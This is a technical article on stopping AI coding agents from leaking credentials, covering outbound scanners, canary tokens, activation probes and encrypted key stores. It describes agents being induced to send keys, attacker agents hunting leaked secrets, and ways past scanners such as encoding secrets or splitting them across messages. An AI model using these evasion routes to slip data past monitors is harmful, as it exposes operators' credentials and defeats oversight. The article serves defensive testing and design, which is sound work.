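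ZeroClaw redacts by default. Its blocking mode replaces the original answer with a safe fallback message. Redaction is a reasonable default for chat, where a false alarm usually hides only a few words and the user can ask again. It is a weaker choice when a rule may match only half of a credential, as gloamy's rules do with AWS keys in a .env file.

AgentZero has the same default and also uses it for any action it doesn't recognise, so an operator who misspells "block" gets redaction. A program should exit at startup if a security setting is invalid, or at least report which mode it is using.

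ZeroClaw's configuration reference lists high-entropy tokens among the detector's targets and includes an example that combines blocking with a sensitivity of 0.9. If raising the sensitivity also raises the entropy threshold, as it does in Revka, 0.9 would require 4.625 bits per character, more than any 24-character string can score. An operator can check this by sending a few hundred random keys through the filter.

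### How redaction damages legitimate output

The tests of *revka 2026.6.12* include an image path that the detector would partly replace with a placeholder if it didn't skip media markers. The chat program would then look for a file that doesn't exist, and the user would get a reply without the picture.

The damage can be worse when another program reads the output. Lists of software packages often include a long Base64 checksum for each package, which the installer uses to verify the download. If an agent edits such a list and a scanner redacts the checksums, the installation fails. A redacted commit hash also makes a Git command fail. Either error may appear much later, in a system whose users don't know that a scanner changed the text.

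The model wrote the correct value, and unless the agent program reports the change, the conversation doesn't show that a different one was sent. The model may then look for a fault in its own code or repeat the same call.

Redaction suits text that people read, while blocking is better for commands, code, configuration files and structured requests. A blocked call should return an error that identifies the rule and the field but doesn't repeat the value. The agent can then remove the credential or ask for help. When the scanner redacts a credential, it should replace it with an obvious placeholder so that nobody mistakes the result for a real value.

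LangWatch's *secrets redaction* treats excessive redaction as a bug as severe as a leak. Its less certain rules act only if the value's entropy and mix of characters resemble those of a real credential, and they leave commit hashes and UUIDs alone. Weighting the two errors equally is sensible for records that developers need for debugging and that stay inside the organisation. A message to a public website needs a stricter rule, because nobody can take back a credential once it has been sent.

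### Revoking a leaked credential

Deleting the message that leaked a credential doesn't remove the recipient's copy, so the operator has to revoke the credential after a confirmed leak.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes how quickly attackers can use a leaked credential. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language model agents plan and carry out security tests, to search GitHub for the credentials of business applications. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an agent found a credential, signed in as the application and, five minutes after starting its search, began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's storage service for keys and other credentials. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface,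 but the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five minutes describe one observed case, not an average. They are counted from the start of the search, when the credential may already have been public for months, so they don't measure how long a defender has after a leak. Still, the case shows that a team that revokes keys through a weekly maintenance process will be too late once an attacker starts looking. An attacker who induces an agent to send a key doesn't need to search.

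Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft had seen both state-sponsored and financially motivated groups add ARTEX to their tools by November, four months after its release. In one campaign that began with password guessing, a group went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

GitGuardian tested how well such an agent finds credentials by planting nine in the configuration files, old commits and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository. The agent was a version of ARTEX without a dedicated secret scanner. In every run in which it investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the instructions asked only for a general security review. One of the eight was an AWS key that the next commit had deleted, so removing a key from the latest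 version of a file offers little protection. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery.

An operator can handle a confirmed leak in this order:

1. Revoke the credential at the service that issued it. If an important system depends on it, issue a replacement first, but only if the switch takes minutes. An outage is usually better than leaving an attacker with access.
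2. Search the service's access records for everything that the credential did while it was exposed. New keys, accounts and permissions matter most, because an attacker can use them after the original key stops working.
3. Remove the remaining copies from logs, session files and repositories.
4. Find out how the agent obtained the credential and why it was able to send it.

A blocked attempt is less urgent, but the operator should still replace the credential soon. If the model wrote the credential in a reply, the value was in the context window, and the agent program had probably already sent it to the model provider.

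Software can shorten the first step. The scanner documented in *pleno dlp@v0.61.0* can revoke GitHub, GitLab, Slack and AWS credentials, as well as restricted Stripe keys, from the command line. It records each attempt and has a trial mode for at least some services. Automatic revocation needs stronger evidence than blocking because a mistake can shut down a production service. Proof that a known secret value reached the wrong host is strong enough, unlike a high entropy score.

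### Testing the scanner

A useful test measures recall on fake credentials and the false-positive rate on real harmless traffic. In *hardening redaction in my pi*, Spence describes a small test of this kind for a coding agent. He filled a repository with synthetic credentials, ran the agent with risky prompts, labelled each run and searched the raw session files for leaks. He recorded separately whether a run finished and whether it leaked, because an agent can complete its task and still expose a key, or fail before it reaches the scanner.

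The same method extends to every exit:

1. **Generate the credentials.** Produce random fake keys in every format that the agents use, with correct lengths and checksums. Include keys without a prefix, ordinary passwords and the UUIDs that some services accept. Published sample keys are unsuitable because some scanners ignore them. Give each value a number so that any copy can be traced to its test.
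2. **Send them through every exit.** Put each format in chat replies, web addresses, headers, JSON bodies, name lookups, commits, attachments and calls to the model provider. Twelve formats and eight exits make 96 combinations. Direct the traffic to a server under the tester's control, and count what arrives there. The scanner's own log can't show what it missed.
3. **Test the whole agent.** Ask it to summarise a settings file, explain a failed login and report its recent tool calls. Repeat each task, since a model may expose a value in one run and omit it in the next. Afterwards, search replies, logs, session files and temporary files for the fake keys.
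4. **Replay harmless traffic.** Record at least a week of ordinary messages, including code reviews, image uploads and signed links. Two people should review the alerts, because some will turn out to be real leaks. Protect the recording as carefully as a credential store, and delete it when it is no longer needed.
5. **Choose the thresholds.** Try several settings on half of the material and measure the chosen one on the other half. Otherwise the settings may fit the peculiarities of one sample. Report the results by rule, exit and key length.
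6. **Test failures.** Stop the scanner, send an oversized request and load an invalid configuration. Check whether messages stop or go out unscanned.

If a scanner makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Catching all 30 test keys of one format therefore shows only that the scanner misses fewer than about 10% of keys in that format, while catching all 300 in a larger test would lower that limit to about 1%. To show that it meets the 0.03% false-positive rate from the review budget above, the scanner would have to process about 10,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

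The operator should repeat the test whenever a rule changes, a provider changes its key format or the agent program gains a new way to send data. Every leak or false alarm found in use should become a permanent test case. ZeroClaw's February change came with separate tests of the blocking mode for chat channels, its gateway and WebSocket connections. The change also added the leak guard to the OpenAI-compatible interface, but its list of targeted tests includes none for that interface. A table of exits and formats makes such a gap easy to spot.

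## What the scanners miss and what recovers part of it

A test with fake credentials shows how many a scanner misses, but the fix depends on why it missed them. Some gaps, such as the hexadecimal keys and web addresses that Revka's entropy check skips, need only a better rule. Four causes are harder to address: credentials that look like ordinary text, credentials that change form before they leave, credentials that leave in pieces, and traffic that no scanner receives in readable form.

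### Credentials that look like ordinary text

Credentials without a standard pattern, including passwords and database logins, made up more than half of the leaks GitGuardian detected, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* (2025).

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro published a study of such credentials in text that a coding agent had saved. Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", it adds the approved command to a settings file in the project folder, often word for word, so a password typed into the command is saved too. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122 held credentials, with 1,379 different ones in total. The total rose to 2,539 credentials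 in 1,994 repositories when Apiiro added older versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts.

More than a third of the 1,379 credentials gave direct access to a database. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro on why scanners struggle to detect them. Scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, but a password typed after a command's password option is an ordinary word in a command line. Apiiro writes that Gitleaks and TruffleHog "mostly let it through".

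In the published counts, Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files and TruffleHog flagged 643. Running both sets of rules flagged 907 files, or 81%, far more than either set alone. Both tools flagged only 300 of the files, and both missed 215. But these counts are per file, so a file containing a recognisable token and a plain password counts as flagged even if the scanner detected only the token. The miss rate for plain passwords is therefore probably higher than 19%.

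Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports a separate count by GitGuardian, which found 31,088 different credentials uploaded in these files between January 2025 and 7 November 2026. Of these, 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them.

These files are better evidence about agents than most repository tests because they contain the text of tool calls. If a check using the same rules had run before each call, it would have scanned the same commands and probably missed many of the same passwords.

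Known-value matching catches passwords that the runtime issued, but not those that a user typed. To catch typed passwords, an operator can write a context rule for each common program that accepts a password on the command line. Someone has to maintain these rules, and the rules must ignore commands that only name a variable, or they will flag the safe way to pass a password.

Blocking the file where credentials collect takes less effort. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends rejecting any push that adds the settings file, regardless of its contents, and scanning the contents of every push. The file name rule catches plain passwords in the settings file, and the content scan catches recognisable tokens in other files. The name rule checks only newly added files, so a copy that Git already tracks can keep collecting passwords until someone removes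 it. It also covers only the file names the operator thought to list, and Apiiro found credentials in agents' memory files and deployment notes as well.

### Values altered before sending

An agent can encode or rewrite a credential before sending it, either because an attacker asked it to or because the task requires it. The usual countermeasure is to decode text before scanning it.

Scanning takes more computation with each layer of encoding the scanner tries to undo. A scanner that tries three decoders on each message, and then all three again on each result, may have to search 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 versions of the text. It also needs to limit the size of the decoded output, since a small compressed file can expand to many gigabytes. Decoding text that was never encoded produces random-looking characters, so the scanner should check the results against pattern rules and known secret values but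 skip the entropy check.

Decoding reverses only standard, published encodings. A model can also describe a secret in words or rearrange it, and the scanner has no list of such changes to undo.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how much text-based defences miss. They built a prototype with three monitors: a probe that reads the model's internal state, planted canary credentials, and a running estimate of how much each conversation has leaked. They compared it with simpler defences on attack prompts from four public collections and on 1,000 harmless prompts that included legitimate tool use:

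| Defence | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Output sanitizer | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
| Canary text detector | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Canary detector and input filter | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Prototype without the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

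The output sanitizer, the closest of these to an ordinary outbound scanner, missed 45% of the attacks. Its 8% false-alarm rate is as much of a problem. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages a day with 20 leaks, it would produce about 8,000 false alerts. Even the full prototype would produce about 1,800, and only about 1% of its alerts would be real.

The 71% result without the probe is hard to explain, and Chauhan and Revankar do not explain it. Without the probe, the prototype has only the canary detector, which caught 30% in this test, and the running estimate, which they say cannot catch a large leak in a single turn.

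### A probe inside the model

The probe avoids the problem of altered text by reading the model's activations before it writes anything. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every position in the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the model is about to use a credential, some of these numbers may differ from their usual values, whatever form the credential later takes in the output.

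Chauhan and Revankar read the activations at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both the credential and the attacker's request. In these models, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so if the credential comes before the request, its activations are the same whether or not the request follows.

For each of the last eight layers, they average the activations over these final positions and measure how far the average lies from its normal value:

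distance = √( sum of (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + 0.001) )

Here zᵢ is one number in the averaged list, and μᵢ and σᵢ² are its mean and variance over 500 harmless prompts. Dividing by the variance gives less weight to numbers that fluctuate even on harmless prompts, and the added 0.001 prevents division by values near zero. A small neural network with 9,473 parameters turns the eight distances into a single score. If the score is too high, the agent program can stop the model before it writes its first word.

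On a separate set of prompts with the open model Qwen-2.5 7B, the probe gave an attack a higher score than a harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. Searching the output for the credential's exact text scored 73% on the same measure. The probe also worked on encodings held out of its training data.

Its F1 score in that test, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99, implying a recall of at least 98%. In the table above, the same kind of probe detected 88% at the same false-positive rate. The lower figure is safer to plan with because it comes from a mixture of attacks. Chauhan and Revankar describe the near-perfect scores as laboratory results and ask for independent replication.

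The probe works only with models whose activations the operator can access, which excludes the commercial models that most coding agents call over the network. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. They also left out credentials in tool-call arguments, which they call a severe blind spot because agents mostly use credentials there.

### The model's certainty as a signal

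Some model providers don't expose activations but do expose, along with the text, the probability that the model gave to each possible next piece of its output. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses these probabilities to detect a credential while the model is still writing it.

Predictive entropy uses the same formula as an entropy scanner, but p is the model's probability for a possible next piece of text instead of a character's share of the string. H therefore measures how unsure the model is about what to write next. If four pieces are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one piece has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, H is 0.08 bits.

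A random key has high string entropy, but predictive entropy falls when a model repeats the key. The model is copying the key from its context window, so it assigns each successive token a probability near 1.

Tapwal and colleagues prove a limit on how uncertain a model can be while it copies reliably. If the model gives the correct piece a probability of at least q, and its vocabulary has V pieces, then:

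H ≤ h(q) + (1 − q) × log₂(V − 1)

where h(q) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities q and 1 − q. The maximum occurs when the remaining probability is spread evenly over all the other pieces. For q = 0.9 and V = 32,000, the limit is 0.47 + 0.1 × 14.97, or 1.97 bits. Divided by the highest possible entropy, 14.97 bits, that is 0.13. (The paper gives 0.153, which does not follow from its formula.)

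In 195 test tasks, outputs that leaked a credential had an average predictive entropy of 0.094 on this scale, and clean outputs averaged 0.183. Both groups had a standard deviation of 0.14, so they overlapped heavily. The proof shows that copying a credential lowers the entropy, but low entropy is not proof of a leak, because copying a commit hash, quoting a file or finishing a common phrase also lowers it.

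PRISM combines predictive entropy with other signals, such as text that looks like an identifier, in a risk score from 0 to 1. It masks the current piece at a score of 0.30 or higher and stops the output at 0.60 or higher. Afterwards, it also searches the text for eight-character fragments of registered credentials, which it stores as hashes.

The main test used 2,000 synthetic tasks in which four small open models worked in sequence and could read a repository containing 40 credentials:

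| Defence | Tasks that leaked | Published recall | Share of leaking tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | – |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 7.0% | 9.8% |
| detect-secrets | 43.3% | 27.9% | 39.2% |
| Span Tagger, a trained classifier | 15.0% | 56.2% | 78.9% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 71.2% | 100% |

The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from the leak rates. It helps explain how a defence with a published recall of 71.2% could have stopped every leak. For every method but one, the published recall equals the drop in the leak rate in percentage points. The researchers seem to have divided by all the tasks instead of only those that would have leaked.

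The absence of leaks is weak evidence that predictive entropy helps, however, because a leak in this test meant that a credential appeared verbatim in the final output, and a search for fragments of registered credentials should catch that on its own. In a smaller test of 200 tasks, PRISM let 1.4% leak when it used only its text signals and at least 5.3% when it used only the model's probabilities. If these figures hold elsewhere, an operator whose provider doesn't supply probabilities would lose little.

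The claim of no false alarms is also doubtful. Tapwal and colleagues report that 30.8% of the clean tasks scored between 0.65 and 0.75, which is above the level at which PRISM is supposed to stop the output. They also leave encoded and fragmented leaks, the hardest cases for a text scanner, to future work.

### Planted credentials

A canary credential, or honeytoken, is a fake credential that no task requires. If it appears in outbound traffic, something has gone wrong, so the false-positive rate is very low. The canary detector flagged none of the 1,000 harmless prompts, which puts its true false-positive rate below about 0.3%.

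How often canaries catch a thief depends on how many there are. Suppose the agent's context window contains m real credentials and k canaries, and an attacker who cannot tell them apart obtains one at random. The chance that it is a canary is k/(m + k). If it is, the scanner recognises it with probability 1 − β, where β is the share of leaked canaries that it misses. If the attacker picks a real credential, the canary detector has nothing to find. The chance of detection is therefore:

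P = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

With 3 real credentials and 6 canaries, k/(m + k) is 6/9. Chauhan and Revankar's scanner recognised 99% of single leaked canaries in a small test, so the miss rate β is 0.01 and the probability of detection P is 0.667 × 0.99, or 66%. Nearly all of the remaining 34% is the chance that the attacker picks a real credential.

| Canaries, with 3 real credentials | Detected if β = 1% | Detected if β = 50% |
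|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.5% | 25% |
| 6 | 66% | 33% |
| 12 | 79% | 40% |
| 27 | 89% | 45% |

Each additional canary helps less than the one before, and adding more cannot make up for a scanner that misses altered values. A β of 50% is plausible, given that the canary detector caught only 30% of the attacks in the comparison above.

Taking more than one credential is riskier for the attacker. Only 3 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine strings contain no canary, so an attacker who takes two at random takes at least one canary 92% of the time. An agent that sends a whole settings file, as the NordLayer assistant did, sends every canary in it.

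The formula fails when the context shows which credential is real. If a key appears beside the name of the service that accepts it, or the transcript shows a tool using it, an attacker can ask for that one. The factor k/(m + k) then falls towards zero, however many canaries there are. The same happens if the canaries don't look like real credentials. Chauhan and Revankar generate theirs from the frequencies of neighbouring characters in real credentials of each format, adding random noise to limit the influence of any single real credential. For a format with a checksum, such as GitHub's, the generator must also compute a valid checksum.

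Canaries work best when m is zero, because any credential the attacker obtains is then fake and P is 1 − β. A credential broker makes this possible by keeping real credentials outside the agent.

Canaries have drawbacks. An agent may try to use one for its work and fail to log in. A canary in the context window also goes to the model provider at every step, so an egress proxy must exempt that route or it will raise constant alarms. A canary in a file the agent has no reason to open avoids this problem, and its first appearance in a call to the provider shows that the agent has read too much. If the canary is a working login to an empty account, logging in can trigger an alarm even if the scanner missed the leak.

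### Values spread over several messages

A scanner that checks each message separately can miss a credential that leaves in pieces, because no piece matches a rule. In *One request looks clean. Five requests leak your AWS key*, Waldrep describes how his proxy Pipelock counters this. It keeps up to 64 KB of recent outbound text for each session, discards anything older than five minutes, and applies its pattern rules to the combined text at every request.

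Memory use is modest, at about 650 MB for 10,000 sessions, but the proxy has to search up to 64 KB again for every short request. Joining unrelated pieces can also create a match that none of them contained. According to Waldrep, the proxy still misses pieces that the agent encoded first, pieces sent too far apart to fit in the window, and traffic that arrives from changing addresses.

Pipelock blocks the request that completes the match, but by then the recipient already has the rest of the secret. A scanner that has the secret values to compare against can block earlier, because eight characters are enough to identify a random base-62 key. With 50 keys of 24 characters, the chance that any eight-character run from them appears by accident in a full buffer of random text is about one in four million. The scanner can therefore block after a third of a key has left. Fragments of human-chosen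 passwords would cause many more false alarms.

Even hashed fragments need careful storage, because an intruder can recover them by guessing. One graphics card can test all of the about 218 trillion eight-character base-62 strings in hours. Once the intruder knows one fragment, finding the next takes at most 62 guesses, because the two share seven characters. The scanner should hash fragments with a secret key that it stores somewhere the agent cannot reach.

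Pipelock also limits how much random-looking data a session can send. It adds up the Shannon entropy of everything sent in the last five minutes and reacts when the total exceeds 4,096 bits. A random 24-character key has only about 102 bits, so a session could send 40 such keys before exceeding the limit. This makes the check better suited to detecting bulk transfers than the theft of one key. Ordinary prose scores about 4 bits per character by the same formula, so about a thousand characters of harmless text could also reach the limit if Pipelock counts all text alike. Waldrep considers this check less reliable than the buffer and recommends a warning instead of a block.

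Chauhan and Revankar's monitor counts only the information that replies reveal about the agent's credentials. After each reply, a trained critic model compares how well the reply fits the real credentials and 16 sets of decoys. A reply that fits all 17 sets equally well scores 0, and one that clearly points to the real set scores the maximum of log₂(17), or about 4.09 bits. The monitor adds up the scores over the conversation, starts removing suspicious text at 90% of a chosen budget, and blocks the reply at 100%. With a budget of 10 bits, three strongly revealing replies are enough to trigger a block.

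The test used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight turns that leaked a little information. Searching for the exact credential caught none of them. Canaries caught 6%, and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, caught 12%. Cumulative accounting caught 90%, on average at turn 9, with no false blocks.

The test is small, and the researchers wrote all the conversations themselves. Catching 45 of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 79% to 96%, even for conversations of this kind. The five it missed leaked early and ended before the total reached the budget. The score is also only an estimate, in theory a lower bound on the information that leaked, so a low total does not prove that a conversation was safe.

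By the time the monitor reacts, part of the credential has already been sent. This may not matter much for a long random key, because an attacker who has 3 of 24 base-62 characters still has to guess the other 21, which contain about 125 bits of entropy. But leaking three characters of a short password could make the rest easy to guess.

The monitor tracks one conversation at a time, so its budget resets with each new session. An operator can prevent this by keeping a total for each credential across all sessions, but must then store that history and deal with false alarms that accumulate over time. The agent program should also count tool-call arguments toward the total, as Chauhan and Revankar recommend for any real deployment.

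### Content the scanner never receives

A better detector still cannot find secrets in text it never receives. Depending on where the scanner sits, this includes text in connections that a proxy relays without decrypting, data that a program encrypted itself, images, and files that leave the machine by another route.

The settings files that Claude Code saved got out in several such ways. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera searched about 46,500 published software packages and found 428 copies of the file, 33 of them containing working credentials, which developers had published along with their code. According to Infobae, GitGuardian found 613 credentials from these files in public images on Docker Hub, where developers share packaged programs, and one Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of a single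 image. A scanner on the agent's network connection would have missed all of this if the developer uploaded the package from another machine, so the check has to take place when someone builds the package.

Scanners can also miss messages between agents, because agents running in the same program share text without using the network. Tapwal and colleagues point out that each agent in a sequence gets another chance to repeat a credential. If each of three later agents has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. PRISM checks each agent's output before the others can read it, so it adds delay at every step, not just when text leaves the system.

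The scanner can run text recognition on images before searching them for credentials. This is much slower than searching text, and one misread character prevents an exact match, so the scanner has to accept near matches to known credentials.

If the content stays unreadable, the operator can still limit where it goes and how much is sent. A default-deny list, which permits only approved hosts, works even on encrypted traffic, but someone has to maintain it. A coding agent may need only a few dozen hosts, but for an agent that does research on the open web, the list would block almost every link. The operator can run that agent's browsing in a separate process that holds no credentials and keep the strict list for the process that holds them.

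A volume limit for each destination adds some protection against leaks through approved hosts. If an agent normally sends a documentation site 200 kB a day, the operator might set a daily limit of 1 MB. That would interrupt the upload of a whole repository, such as the uploads attributed to xAI's coding tool, but it would not stop a 40-character key, which takes up 0.004% of the limit.

Limits on the number of requests, or on new host names under one domain, work better against slow leaks. If sending a credential out takes 40 requests and the limit for an unfamiliar host is 20 a day, the transfer takes two days instead of a few seconds. That gives a reviewer time to notice, but only if reaching the limit raises an alert. The operator also has to set each limit from recorded traffic, because a legitimate job that sends an unusual amount of data, such as a first backup, will exceed it.

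## Storing credentials encrypted and decrypting them only at run time

Scanners and volume limits act on credentials that the agent or one of its scripts can already read. Operators can make such access rarer by storing credentials encrypted. Decrypting them only at run time goes further, because the program holds a credential in plain text only in memory and only when a call needs it. The protection depends mostly on who else can access the decryption key.

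### Encryption that detects changes

Authenticated encryption hides a value and shows whether anyone has changed it. The program encrypts the value with a key (a random number that it also uses to decrypt) and a nonce (a number it uses only once with that key). This produces the ciphertext (the scrambled value) and a tag (a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key). Of these four, only the key has to stay secret.

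ZeroClaw uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely adopted encryption scheme. The ChaCha20 half turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bytes and XORs this keystream with the plain text, flipping each bit of the text where the keystream has a 1. Applying the same keystream again restores the text. If a program reused a nonce, two credentials would share a keystream, and anyone who knew one of them could work out the other. Lecture slides from UT Austin therefore call for a unique nonce for every use of a key. Picking 12-byte nonces at random is safe enough here, because the chance of a repeat among n encryptions is about n²/2⁹⁷, or 1 in 160 quadrillion after a million encryptions.

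XOR alone does not protect against tampering, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. With an API key, this only produces a key that doesn't work. But a stored database address contains a host name as well as a password, and someone who knew the host name could change it without knowing the encryption key.

Poly1305 computes the tag that prevents this. It takes two secret numbers, r and s, from the start of the keystream, cuts the ciphertext and a record of its length into 16-byte blocks c₁ to c_q, and calculates:

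tag = ((c₁ × r^q + c₂ × r^(q−1) + … + c_q × r) mod (2¹³⁰ − 5) + s) mod 2¹²⁸

Before decrypting, the program repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored tag. A change to any block changes the sum, and a forger who doesn't know r and s cannot compute the new tag. For a 40-character credential, a forged value has less than a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing. A wrong key also fails this check because it gives a different r and s.

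### ZeroClaw's store, step by step

The source code of ZeroClaw's store shows how it handles a 40-character API key:

1. It looks for a master key in the file ~/.zeroclaw/.secret_key. If the file does not exist, it generates 32 random bytes, writes them there and restricts the file to the owner's account.
2. It generates a random 12-byte nonce.
3. It encrypts the API key, which gives 40 bytes of ciphertext and a 16-byte tag.
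4. It joins the nonce, ciphertext and tag, writes the 68 bytes as 136 hexadecimal digits, and puts "enc2:" in front. The configuration file holds only this text.
5. To use the API key, the program reads the master key, checks the tag and decrypts the value. If the tag is wrong, it returns an error and no text.

An early version of ZeroClaw's store encrypted credentials unless the operator set `secrets.encrypt` to false. ZeroClaw's February configuration reference (ZeroClaw, 2026) describes provider keys as encrypted when that setting is true. Since then, ZeroClaw 0.7.3 has introduced a new configuration format, and Releasebot lists secret handling among the areas that version 0.8.2 hardened in June. An operator should therefore check that every credential in the configuration file begins with "enc2:" rather than rely on the documented default.

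That check matters even when encryption is on, because the store accepts a value without a prefix as plain text. If someone pastes a key into the file by hand, the agent works normally and nothing warns them that the key is unencrypted. The version 0.1.7 reference also describes sub-agent keys as stored encrypted, but it has no such note for the keys of individual model routes.

The code handles some failures less safely than it could. On Windows, if it cannot restrict the master key file to one account, it logs a warning and continues. If the master key file has disappeared, it creates a new one, even when it was only trying to decrypt. The old credentials then fail to decrypt, with a message about a wrong key or tampered data. Any credential added afterwards depends on the new key, so restoring the old key file from a backup would make that credential unreadable. KeyClaw's *Security Policy*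 has a better rule, which treats missing or mismatched key material as an error that the operator has to see.

Old installations have a more serious problem because the first version of the store encrypted each credential by XOR with the master key, repeating the key as needed. Anyone who had the ciphertext and knew 32 consecutive characters of the credential could XOR the two to recover the whole master key. ZeroClaw's fix replaced this cipher with ChaCha20-Poly1305, and the store can convert old values to the new format. But the conversion uses the same master key, so an old backup or commit could still expose credentials that ZeroClaw encrypted properly later. An operator who has ever had values beginning with "enc:" should create a new master key, enter the credentials again and replace any credential that the old copies contain.

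The tag protects each value separately, so it doesn't detect when someone moves a valid value from one setting to another. It also doesn't protect the settings around the value. ZeroClaw's configuration file can hold a provider's web address in plain text next to the encrypted key. If someone changed the address, the program would decrypt the key as usual and send it to the new address. The agent should not be able to edit this file, and destination binding should cover the keys in it.

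### Where to keep the master key

Encrypting 20 credentials leaves the operator with one master key to protect. Many agent programs keep it in a file on the same machine. Paperclip, which manages agents, creates such a file during setup. Its claim that the key never leaves the machine is true only if no backup or synchronised folder includes the file. ZeroClaw stores its master key in the same folder as its default configuration file, so a copy of that folder contains everything needed to decrypt the credentials. Netclaw (*Secrets Management*) keeps its keys and its encrypted file in separate folders, so an operator can exclude the keys from a backup. Netclaw cannot recover the credentials if the key folder is lost, so someone has to store a copy of that folder elsewhere.

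File permissions keep out other accounts but not other programs running under the same account. If the agent's shell runs as the user who owns the master key file, a script the agent starts can read that file and the encrypted credentials, then decrypt every credential.

With a passphrase, the program doesn't have to store the master key. It computes the key from the passphrase using a function, such as scrypt or Argon2id, that is deliberately slow and needs a lot of memory. KeyClaw uses scrypt. ZeptoClaw uses Argon2id and stores a random 16-byte salt with each encrypted value so that it can compute the same key again.

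The slowness matters when someone steals the encrypted file and tries to guess the passphrase. Suppose each guess takes a tenth of a second on one processor core and the thief rents 1,000 cores. The thief would need about 121 days on average to find a passphrase of eight random lowercase letters. With an ordinary hash, one graphics card that tests ten billion guesses per second would find it in about 10 seconds. If the passphrase were instead four words chosen at random from a list of 7,776, the 1,000 cores would take about 5,800 years against the slow function.

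When an agent restarts unattended, nobody is there to type the passphrase. KeyClaw can instead read the passphrase from an environment variable, and ZeptoClaw can read the master key itself from one. Anyone who can read that variable doesn't need to guess, so the slow key-derivation function no longer helps. If the agent program passes its whole environment to the commands it starts, each command also receives the passphrase or key needed to decrypt every stored credential.

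Operating systems have an encrypted store for keys and passwords, called a keychain, which normally unlocks when the user logs in. IronClaw, another agent program, can keep its master key there. *credential protection*, a documentation page for a store with the same design, recommends the keychain but suggests an environment variable for containers and build servers, which usually have no login session to unlock a keychain. The page also claims that keys can be rotated without re-encrypting every credential. That can't be true when the master key is rotated, because the design computes each credential's key from it.

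A keychain keeps the master key out of ordinary file copies, but its protection against local programs varies. macOS can limit an entry to particular programs, though permission for an interpreter such as Python may extend to every script it runs. On Linux, any program in the unlocked session can read entries in common keychains.

An external vault or key management service keeps the master key on another machine. HashiCorp's *Encrypt Boundary configuration values* describes this for Boundary, a program that controls access to servers. The operator marks the sensitive values in a configuration file, encrypts them using the service and can then commit the file. Boundary must reach the same service whenever it starts, so an outage of the service can prevent a restart.

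An unattended agent also has to prove its identity to the vault. If it uses a stored token, that token needs protection too. Instead of a token, cloud machines can often use an identity that the cloud provider confirms. Any program on the machine with access to that identity can make the same request, but the vault can log every request and refuse further ones after a theft.

| Master key | Who can still decrypt | How an unattended agent starts |
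|---|---|---|
| File beside the data | Programs under the same account, and anyone who copies both files | It reads the file |
| Computed from a passphrase | Anyone who knows or guesses the passphrase | It needs a stored copy of the passphrase or key |
| Operating system's keychain | Programs that the unlocked keychain serves | It often needs another source, because nobody logs in |
| External vault | Programs that can use the machine's identity or token | It identifies itself, if the vault is reachable |

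For an agent with a shell, the most useful change is to run the shell under a different account from the program that decrypts the credentials. A master key file is then adequate on a single machine, since the agent's commands can't read it. Without separate accounts, a vault or keychain mainly protects the credentials if someone copies the files they are stored in.

### One credential from storage to deletion

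Suppose an agent uses a token to publish software packages to a company's registry. The agent program keeps the token encrypted, decrypts it for each upload and passes it to the upload command in an environment variable. The program and its commands run under the same account, and the master key is in a file.

| Stage | Form of the token | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Ciphertext in the configuration file | Programs that can read the master key file too |
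| Decrypted | Plain text in the agent program's memory | The program, its plug-ins and the machine's administrator |
| Passed on | Plain text in the command's environment | The command, programs it starts and others under the same account |
| Used | Plain text inside an encrypted connection | The registry and any proxy that decrypts TLS |
| Erased | Overwritten memory | Nobody, unless a copy remains elsewhere |

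The table omits the model because a well-built program never puts the token in the context window. With ZeroClaw's web request tool, for example, the model names a credential profile, such as "github", and the program adds the authorization header. However, the program reads the profile's token from an environment variable, so the encrypted store does not protect it, and the token stays readable while the program runs.

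The environment is the most exposed of these places. On Linux, a program can normally read the starting environment of any other program under the same account. Some distributions, including Ubuntu, restrict programs from reading each other's memory but still let them read each other's starting environment. Deleting the variable inside the running command doesn't reliably help, because the operating system may still show the original value until the command exits.

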